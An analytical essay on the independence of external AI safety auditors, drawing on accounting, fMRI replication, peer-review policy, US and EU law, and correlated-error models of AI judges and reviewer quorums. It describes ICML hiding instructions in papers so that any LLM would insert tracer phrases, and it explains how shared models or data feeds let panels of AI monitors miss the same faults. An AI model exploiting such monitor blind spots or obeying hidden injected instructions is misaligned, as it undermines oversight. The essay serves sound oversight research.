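Replication with new data protects against chance errors. If a test wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time, two laboratories that study a nonexistent effect will both report one only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But this calculation assumes the test works. If both laboratories use a test with the same defect, they may agree only because of that defect. The result is a shared miss, a fault that the author and the checker both overlook for the same reason.

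Brain imaging provides a well-documented case. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of small blocks of the brain. Researchers look for clusters of neighbouring blocks that respond together, and use software to work out how large a cluster could arise by chance. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the three most common software packages on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They divided the scans into random groups and analysed them as though the people had been performing a task. Because there was no real difference between the groups, only about 5% of the comparisons should have found one, but in some settings up to 70% did.

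Different teams had written the packages, but all three relied on a similar mathematical assumption about how quickly the resemblance between neighbouring blocks fades with distance. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software allowed for. A laboratory that checked its result with another of the packages would have repeated the mistake. At a 70% error rate, two laboratories looking for an effect that did not exist would both find a false cluster about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The clusters would not always be in the same place, but some regions produced more of them than others, which made false agreement more likely.

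Eklund and his colleagues exposed the fault by using a different method, the permutation test, which shuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often a cluster as large as the original appears. The test does not need the faulty assumption, and its error rate in comparisons between two groups was close to the intended 5%. The team could run millions of analyses because other researchers had shared their scans publicly.

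The damage was smaller than early reports suggested. The authors at first questioned some 40,000 studies but later withdrew that figure. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the most affected settings. Many of those may still be right, since a poor test can still detect a strong effect.

If one laboratory reports an effect on memory and a second, using a different test, finds none, the first result may be wrong, or the two tests may measure different things. Repeating the original method helps rule out chance, and changing it helps rule out a fault in the method, so a surprising result needs both. AI auditors face the same choice when deciding whether to rerun a developer's test or write their own.

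### Reviews written with AI

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could give a paper's reviewers a new shared tool. Medical journals have concentrated on confidentiality. In *Use of AI by Reviewers*, part of its January 2026 revision, ICMJE tells reviewers to follow the journal's policy or ask permission, and to disclose any use. Reviewers may have to keep manuscripts out of tools that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the journal explicitly allows it. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that the publisher Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to polish a report they wrote themselves but not to read the manuscript.

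Machine-learning conferences have also tried to keep humans responsible for judging papers. In 2025, NeurIPS barred reviewers from sharing submissions with any LLM. Its 2026 rules allow only a model that the conference supplies, and only on papers selected for an experiment. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also banned LLMs in 2025. In 2026, it assigned some reviewers to a complete ban and let others use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

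The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) relies on reviewers to disclose how they used an LLM. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for the 2027 conference, reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Organisers can then see whether the model changed the verdict, although a dishonest reviewer could have the model write the "original" assessment too.

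These rules have not kept AI out of peer review. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 entirely and had played some part in more than half. Pangram sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but its detector did not classify any human-written review from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

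To catch reviewers who broke their agreement not to use LLMs, ICML hid instructions in each paper telling any LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting papers.

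The trap caught only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, but other methods gave much higher figures. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's detector, which classified 52% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for papers whose authors accepted limited use.

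None of these figures is a reliable count of rule-breakers. The trap mostly caught people who gave an LLM the whole paper and pasted in its answer. The survey relied on volunteers and excluded those already caught. Detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI writing, and the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers. The true rate was probably well above 1.5%, but the detector does not show that it was near half. The detector results from ICLR and ICML also don't confirm each other very strongly, since both came from Pangram.

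ICML also ran a randomised trial. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, it randomly moved 10% to the ban on LLM use. It accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest, so allowing limited use barely changed the acceptance rate. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reviewers of the same paper had begun to miss the same faults. This is plausible because 41% of reviewers under the limited-use policy reported having an LLM check technical correctness, a task the policy did not mention. If three reviewers ask the same model about a proof, they may all accept the same bad step, and the editor would see three separate approvals.

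Organisers can avoid some of this confusion by commissioning the AI review themselves. In 2026, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The label at least lets an editor count the AI's opinion only once, provided the human reviewers have not consulted the same model.

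## Laws and standards for AI auditors

The people writing rules for AI auditors have borrowed far more from accounting than from science. The developer hires a firm, which must not have certain ties to the developer, and the firm writes a report. No law sends a frontier developer's safety claims to an editor who picks the reviewers. Illinois has made such an audit compulsory from 2028, California has written conduct rules for the auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. New York City already required bias audits of hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act already required audits of large online platforms, but neither law targets the safety of frontier models.

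### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the Senate first passed it, and the signed act may differ in places.

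Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still have an incentive to please the developer in the hope of being hired again the next year.

The bill does not define "financial interest". Shares would plainly count, but a consulting contract worth three times the audit fee might not. The bill also has no list of banned services like the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It does require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants' auditing standards require independence, so a court might interpret that phrase to include the profession's independence rules, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the phrase covers only how the auditor does the work.

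The access rule is stronger, requiring that the auditor get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Today an evaluator has to negotiate for this access. It is less clear whether "materials" includes the model itself, so that an auditor could insist on running its own tests.

Developers may also require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. There are good security reasons for this. But the PCAOB can inspect a financial auditor's work because the auditor keeps detailed files, whereas an AI auditor who leaves without notes has little to show anyone who later doubts the result.

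In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the method and the kind of information reviewed. The auditor must also name the people who did the audit and list their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those grounds allow. The copy it sends to the state is also redacted.

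The weakest part is the standard the auditor applies. The auditor mostly checks whether the developer has followed a safety framework that the developer itself wrote, whereas listed companies do not write their own accounting standards. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer decides, for example, what level of ability in a model counts as posing a catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore honestly give a clean report to a company that had made undemanding promises and kept them.

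The bill penalizes developers but not auditors, even those who sign careless reports. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the bill covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Nobody inspects the auditors' work, and the bill requires neither auditor rotation nor a cooling-off period. Developers share the state's costs of running the scheme, much as listed companies fund the PCAOB, but that money does not pay for the audits.

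### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors in some detail but do not require any developer to hire one.

From 1 January 2029, *AB 1405* (2026), which CalMatters reproduces, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would presumably not count unless state law called for it.

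Registered auditors must turn down an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. They also may not evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. This explicit ban on self-review, which the Illinois bill lacks, would stop an evaluation firm from auditing safety tests it had written for a developer.

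The auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it was given. A reader could then tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. However, the auditor delivers the report to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so outside readers may never see these limitations.

Enforcement depends on complaints, since no one routinely inspects auditors. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem. Few outsiders will know enough about an audit to complain, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff. The law forbids firms to silence or punish employees who report violations.

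The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's ethics code and attestation standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Two firms auditing the same developer could therefore be subject to different rules. The accountants' rules are older and more detailed, but they were not written with evaluators who want a job at an AI laboratory in mind.

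### The shrinking job ban

The employment rule changed more than most of the bill. In the first version that CalMatters records, auditors could not take a job with a company within 12 months of finishing its audit. A later draft also barred them from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The enacted rule bars an individual from seeking, soliciting, negotiating for or accepting a job with the auditee only "while participating in the audit". She can apply as soon as her work on the audit ends, whereas the earlier drafts would have made her wait a year.

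The ban on auditing a former employer remains but is narrower. It now covers only people who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. For example, it applies to someone who recently left the developer's safety testing team, but not to someone who left its billing department.

The final rule is stricter than the drafts in one respect, because it covers an auditor who discusses a job during the audit and accepts it a year later. But it doesn't cover an auditor who hopes for an offer without discussing one. California's drafts covered any job, so they would have gone further than the American cooling-off rule for financial auditors, but the enacted law does less.

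A 12-month ban would have made it harder for evaluation firms to recruit, because few people can do this work and many of them might like to join a frontier developer one day. But the same facts make the prospect of a job with a developer a stronger temptation in AI than in accounting, where an auditor has thousands of other possible employers.

### Who may be called independent

California's other law, *SB 813* (2026; CalMatters database), creates a state-approved title, "independent verification organisation". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. The law does not require developers to hire such a body or undergo an audit, and Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

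The agency must consider whether an applicant can manage conflicts of interest, has no "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, and reaches its conclusions free from that party's control. The applicant may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result.

An earlier draft of the law was stricter about financial ties. Its definition excluded any body with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assessed. Legislators dropped "financial" and told the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect the body's judgement. A firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer would have had trouble meeting the draft definition, but under the enacted law the agency decides whether such a firm qualifies.

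The final law also dropped a plan for public standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI systems, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a more advanced one for safety. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they are fit to use them. The agency must also take advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but unlike accounting's standard setter, the working groups have no rule to stop the regulated industry from dominating them.

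The certificate's legal effect also changed. The first version of the bill to address AI let a developer sued for injury or property damage defend itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this defense to a presumption of reasonable care, which the person suing could rebut. Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

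That change probably helps independence more than any clause about conflicts of interest. If a certificate had protected developers from lawsuits, the most lenient certifier would have had the most valuable product. But developers now have less reason to buy an audit that nobody requires.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its main terms. Each company will put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls are effective, and set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The signatories also acknowledge that "it may make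 sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's controls are meant to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, and the staff who oversee them should have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

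The accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the assessments and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but her criticism is correct. A company could hire an evaluator that depends on the company for most of its income, or one that helped to build the company's controls, and still comply with the accord as written.

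In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

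The audit itself has no set date, and the pledges are still voluntary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates. He previously chaired the SEC, so he will know how much detail the financial rules needed.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they will audit against, so a developer in a hurry may ask its new auditor to help write those standards. ICAEW warns accountants about the same risk in readiness reviews. The board committee is also weaker than a listed company's audit committee because, according to published accounts of the accord, it reviews reports and compliance but does not hire the auditor.

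Congress may not fill these gaps soon. Representative Obernolte's office (2026) has a discussion draft of a federal law, *The Great American AI Act*, dated 2 June, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. For now, a developer that operates nationally has only Illinois's binding audit duty to plan for.

### Europe's outside checkers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on notified bodies, which are private organisations that a national authority has approved to check products before sale. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and of that provider's competitors. Neither the body nor its assessors may take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that conflicts with their independence. National authorities monitor notified bodies and can suspend or withdraw their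 approval. Notified bodies must normally carry liability insurance.

This is stricter about services than either American state's rules, but it applies to few systems. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, the provider checks its own work. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as medical devices. Where an outside check applies, the provider generally chooses and pays the notified body.

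Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits developers that sign it to use qualified independent external evaluators for the most capable of these models. A developer can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is understandable while the field is so small, but it also lets a developer avoid external evaluation by setting demanding terms and then reporting that nobody suitable accepted them.

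The Act departs from the client-pays model in one way. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model. The experts must be independent of all AI providers, and the developer does not choose them or decide whether to rehire them. The Commission may use this power only to investigate serious risks or when it lacks the information to judge compliance, so an evaluation is closer to a special investigation than a yearly audit. Still, the power gives Europe a legal route to an auditor the developer did not choose, which neither American state has.

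### Standards from outside government

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 for firms that certify companies' AI management procedures against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, which bars them from selling management-system consultancy and, if they have carried out a client's internal audits, from certifying the same system for two years. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers and sometimes watch them at work.

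A company that certifies an AI developer's paperwork therefore faces a longer wait and closer supervision than an Illinois auditor who assesses the developer's protection against catastrophic risk. The certifier's job is easier, but the comparison suggests that inspections of AI auditors could be organised.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It probably helps evaluators most when they bargain with developers. An evaluator that asks for more access on its own can lose the work to a less demanding rival, but this is less likely if the rival has committed to the same minimum conditions. No government enforces AEF-1, so it helps only as long as evaluators refuse work that doesn't meet those conditions.

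Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe the depth of an audit. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which they regard as about the best of current practice. The fourth is continuous and is the only level meant to rule out deception. They want the first level to become the baseline for all frontier developers and the second to be the near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

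Labelling an audit in this way would help readers. If six developers each announced an external audit in January 2027, outsiders without such a scale would struggle to tell whether any of the auditors had looked beyond the material they were given. A high level would not remove a conflict of interest, however, because an auditor with deep access may still want the contract renewed.

### Whether there is anything to audit against

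Some people argue that compulsory audits should wait because there are no recognised standards for AI auditing and no certified auditors. The new laws partly support this argument. California tells auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Illinois audits begin a year before California's registry has to open, so the first auditors there may not be registered anywhere.

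Standards for auditors already exist, but the objection conflates them with standards for models. Accountants' attestation rules cover claims about things other than past accounts, ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers, and AEF-1 covers evaluators. Desai also describes a commercial scheme, offered jointly by the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC, that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with certification and quarterly retesting of its AI agents.

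Hardly any agreed standards exist for judging the model itself, such as how much help with a bioweapon is too much or how many failures in a thousand attempts make a safeguard inadequate. Training auditors will not supply them, and without them the Illinois auditor has to rely on the developer's own framework.

Financial auditing also became mandatory before its standards were complete. In 1933, Congress required audits for companies selling shares to the public, but American accountants did not adopt their first set of generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. AI auditing is somewhat less prepared than financial auditing was, because by 1933 states had been licensing accountants for decades and accountants had an agreed unit of measurement in the dollar. But a requirement to audit gives people a reason to write standards and train auditors, and a developer that faces no audit has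 little reason to help with either.

A better response to immature standards is to limit what the audit report claims. An auditor who can't say that a model is safe can still say whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the results match the published ones, and what the auditor was not allowed to see. The required contents of the Illinois and California reports would support such conclusions.

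### Finance's protections, and one that finance never needed

The table compares the main texts with the devices that protect independence in American company audits.

| | US company audits | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | EU notified bodies | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Company's audit committee | Developer | No rule | No rule; assessment is optional | Usually the provider, from approved bodies | Developer |
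| Pay | Company, not tied to the result | Developer, not tied to the result | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates, not tied to the result | Provider | Not defined |
| Banned services | A long list | None listed | Auditing one's own work | Left to the agency's criteria | Design work and conflicting consultancy | Not defined |
| Rotation | Lead partner after five years | None | None | None | None | None announced |
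| Cooling-off | One year or more before a senior finance job with the client | None | None after the audit; 12 months for some former employees of the auditee | None specified | None specified | None announced |
| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB, at least every three years | None | Only after a complaint | Yearly report; agency can end the designation | National authorities monitor them | None announced |
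| Auditor's liability | Fines, lawsuits, loss of registration | No penalty in the bill | Removal from registry, referral to attorney general | Loss of designation | Loss of approval; insurance required | None announced |
| Shared models and tools | No rule | No rule | No rule | Applicants disclose their technologies; no limit on sharing | May use assessed systems they need for their operations | No rule announced |

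In a hypothetical case, an evaluation firm wrote a developer's tests for hacking ability, earns 60% of its income from that developer, and uses the developer's own model to grade the results. Its lead auditor signs the report and joins the developer a week later.

The Illinois bill would probably permit all of this. The audit report would have to list the individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether it would have to disclose the firm's dependence on one client. AB 1405 would stop the firm from auditing the tests it wrote. It would allow the lead auditor's move if she did not start looking for the job until the audit was over. Whether it allowed the 60% share and the borrowed model would depend on whether the agency thought they could "reasonably be expected to impair" the firm's objectivity. The EU rules for notified bodies do not apply to general-purpose models,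 but if they did, they would disqualify the firm for its design work.

The tie that these texts handle worst is an auditor's use of a developer's model in its assessments. The EU's AI Act lets a notified body use a high-risk system it has assessed if it needs the system for its operations. The drafters presumably meant ordinary office use, such as screening job applicants with software the body once approved, but the wording does not exclude using the system as a tool in an assessment. The American texts do not mention this practice, except that SB 813 makes applicants disclose the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they plan to use.

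The agency could build a rule on that disclosure by asking applicants which company trained each judge model (an AI model that grades or inspects another's output) and requiring them to repeat important tests with a judge from an unrelated developer. It would not need new legislation to cover other auditors either, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards on independence. Such a rule would cost money, and a judge from another developer may still share training data with the model under test. Before writing the rule, the agency would need some idea of how much a second judge adds when it makes some of the same errors as the first.

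## Theory: how ties and shared methods weaken a check

The rules on auditor independence cover money and jobs in detail and barely touch shared tools. A definition from accounting research helps to compare the damage each can do. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the chance, in the market's estimation, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In other words:

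audit quality = chance of finding a fault × chance of reporting it once found

An auditor who finds 80% of faults and reports half of them discloses the same share of all faults, 40%, as an auditor who finds only 40% and reports them all.

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. DeFond and Zhang (2014) give the other in *A review of archival auditing research*, defining higher audit quality as greater assurance that the financial reports are good. They point out that this also depends on the company's own characteristics and reporting systems, so a careful company makes its auditor look better. DeAngelo's definition is more useful here because it concerns what the auditor would do if there were a fault, and a clean report alone doesn't show whether the AI model is safe or the auditor missed something.

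Payment and employment ties mainly lower the chance that an evaluator reports a problem, since an evaluator who wants another contract may call a dangerous result preliminary. Brundage and colleagues note that bias towards a paying client can be conscious or unconscious. Unconscious bias probably also lowers the chance of finding a problem, since someone who would rather not find one may stop testing early.

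An auditor that uses the same model as the developer is less likely to find the faults that the developer also overlooked, which are the ones the developer most needs an auditor to catch. Sharing a model matters less when the developer knows about a fault and hides it. The auditor's copy of the model may be able to recognise that fault, but the danger is that the developer controls the evidence or the auditor's fee.

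### What a client can threaten

In a companion paper the same year, DeAngelo traced the client's power over its auditor to the cost of learning the client's business. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Suppose a firm's first audit of a company costs it $500,000 in staff time, and each later audit costs $400,000 because the staff already know the company. Firms compete for those later years by bidding the first fee down to $400,000. The winner loses $100,000 in the first year and recovers it by charging $450,000 a year afterwards. It would lose that $50,000 annual profit if the client dismissed it.

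DeAngelo thought the same profits could also keep a firm honest, because a firm caught pleasing one client may lose the others. A simplified version shows how much depends on the number of clients. Suppose a firm has N equally profitable clients. One will leave unless the firm overlooks a fault, and if anyone finds out that the firm did so, which has probability q, all of them will leave. By refusing, the firm keeps N − 1 clients. By giving in, it keeps all N with probability 1 − q. Refusing is more profitable when:

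N × q > 1

With a 5% chance of exposure, the firm needs more than 20 clients for honesty to be more profitable. If it audited only the six companies in the White House accord, the chance of exposure would have to be above one in six.

Many auditors are honest even when it costs them money, so this calculation estimates their temptation rather than predicting what they will do. Simunic and Stein also objected that nobody had yet shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and they found DeAngelo's link between a firm's size and its chance of finding a fault vague. Her point about reporting holds up better. It's bad news for AI auditing, because AI auditors have few possible clients and outsiders can seldom detect what they leave out.

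Changing who pays would weaken the threat directly. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy as possible payers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But they don't recommend any of these arrangements yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers would also have little reason to pay for finding risks that their policies exclude, which would probably include the worst AI catastrophes.

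### Expertise against distance

The familiarity that gives a client power over its auditor also makes the auditor better at the job. People who have worked inside a frontier developer know which safety tests engineers tend to rush and which logs to ask for. Strict independence rules would exclude many of them from auditing.

DeAngelo's formula gives a rough way to weigh a tie's benefits against its harms. A team of former employees might find 70% of a developer's faults but, out of loyalty or hope of further work, report only 60% of what it finds. Its audit quality would be 42% (70% × 60%). A team with no ties that finds 35% and reports 95% of those would have a quality of 33%. The former employees do better unless their chance of reporting falls below about 48%. A tie is worth accepting if it raises the chance of finding a fault by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of reporting it.

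That calculation makes the insiders look better than they are, though, because a developer cares most about suppressing the findings that would delay a product or bring in a regulator. A team that reports 60% of its findings overall may report nearly all the trivial ones and few of the serious ones.

Insiders may have learned the developer's assumptions along with its methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a similar trade-off in systems that run several versions of a program as a safeguard. Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it can also make the versions more alike, so their remaining failures are more likely to coincide. If every AI evaluator trains on the same published list of past incidents, each will get better at finding those problems, but all of them may become less likely to notice a new one.

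Finding problems and reporting them are separate tasks, so different people can do them. A developer's former employees could run the tests while someone with no ties to the developer decides what to publish. This works only if that person sees the raw results, because otherwise the testers can soften a finding before passing it on.

### When both miss the same fault

Suppose a developer's own tests miss 100 out of 1,000 faults, and an outside auditor also misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the auditor catches 90 of those 100, leaving 10 undetected. If they tend to miss the same faults, more than 10 go undetected, even though the auditor still misses 10% of faults overall.

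Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many more. Write pA for the chance that the auditee misses a fault, pB for the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. Score each party 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss minus pA × pB, and the correlation is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)). Rearranging gives:

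chance that both miss = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

With both miss rates at 0.10 and ρ at 0.44, the probability that both miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496. About 50 of the 1,000 faults therefore escape, compared with 10 if their misses were uncorrelated, and the auditor catches only half of the 100 faults the developer missed. Testing her on a general set of faults would not reveal this, because she would still find 900 out of 1,000.

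Ghanem and Al-Bander inferred the 0.44 figure from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones. Those judges were grading text, not auditing a developer, so applying the figure to audits is a guess.

### How much a bigger panel adds

A developer might respond by hiring more auditors. The usual measure of what they add is the effective number of reviewers, meaning how many fully independent reviewers a group with correlated errors is worth. If n reviewers each miss a fault with probability p and their misses are unrelated, the variance of the panel's average miss score is p(1 − p) ÷ n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because the errors no longer cancel as well. Setting the result equal to the variance for a smaller, independent panel gives:

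effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.44, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.39 independent reviewers, nine to 1.99, and a hundred to 2.24. Adding more can never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.27. (The result for nine is about two because 0.44 was calculated from that ratio.) Long before AI judges, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and derived limits on how precise the combined information can be.

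The effective number describes an average, so it may not change when particular decisions improve. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one vote on a panel of seven AI judges with the result of a separate check on the answer. Where at least five judges agreed, the replacement did not change the panel's verdict. On 4–3 votes, it raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In a larger test with a less accurate check, the panel's accuracy still improved, although its effective number did not measurably change. An organisation that can fund only a few independent checks should probably use some of them on cases where its reviewers disagree.

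But in the main test, only 199 of the panel's 569 errors came from 4–3 votes. In the other 370, a larger majority was wrong, so changing a single vote could not have corrected the error.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers look for good papers among 1,000 submissions. They nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of them. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated six.

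We can use those counts to roughly estimate how many good papers all three missed. The second reviewer found six of the 36 good papers that the first reviewer found, or one in six. If she also found one in six of the good papers that the first reviewer missed, the 30 she found there came from a total of 180, and the other 150 are still among the rejects. If the two reviewers have similar tastes, the true number is higher.

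The estimate depends on an assumption about how the reviewers' choices are related, and only reading the rejected papers can confirm it. An expert who read 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated should expect to find at least 36 good ones. An AI auditor could do the same by having someone use a method unlike the judge models' own to examine a random sample of the transcripts that every judge passed.

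### The common-cause floor

In an audit, unlike a vote, one reviewer who finds and reports a fault may be enough. The important number is then the chance that every reviewer misses it. Safety engineers have long calculated the chance that all the backups fail together, as when two pumps share a power supply, and Ghanem and Al-Bander use their method.

They assume that a shared component makes all the reviewers miss a given fault together with probability g. Otherwise each reviewer misses it for reasons of their own with probability r. With k reviewers:

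chance that all miss = g + (1 − g) × r^k

As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but g does not change, so adding similar reviewers cannot reduce the share of missed faults below g. For a miss rate of 0.10 and a correlation of about 0.44, g is 0.046, so at least 4.6% of all faults would escape a panel of any size. A single reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the auditee's would let through only 1%.

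In engineering, the beta factor is the share of misses that have a common cause. Here it is 0.046 ÷ 0.10, or 46%. The engineering standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.5% to 5% for programmable equipment of deliberately different designs. The AI judges came from seven model families, so using models from different companies seems to give much less protection than engineers would expect from different equipment.

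Reviewers can share a data connection as well as a model. If the shared model causes all of them to miss a problem in 3% of cases, and the shared data connection independently does so in 2%, they will all miss the problem in at least 4.9% of cases (1 − 0.97 × 0.98). Replacing the model would still leave the 2% caused by the data connection.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study this second problem in systems where several AI reviewers must approve an action before software carries it out. Suppose three of five approvals are enough, and three of the reviewers read the same out-of-date monitoring feed. That one fault can produce a wrong approval even if every reviewer runs a different model. Adding more reviewers doesn't help if three approvals are still enough. Designers have to give the reviewers separate sources or change the voting rule. An AI auditor who uses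 her own judge model but reads only the logs the developer chose can be misled in the same way.

### Shared faults or hard cases

The floor rests on an assumption that may be wrong, because two people who share no tools or training can still both miss a fault that is hard to find. Software engineers learned this when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write the same program. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that such programs did not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that nobody can assume independence, and that the real degree of dependence is hard to measure.

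The theory, which goes back to the researchers Eckhardt and Lee, assumes only that some cases are harder than others. Suppose nine faults in ten are easy and any reviewer misses them 4% of the time, while the tenth is hard and any reviewer misses it 64% of the time. The average miss rate is 10%. Two reviewers with nothing in common will both miss 4.2% of faults (0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64²), which is close to the 4.96% in the earlier example.

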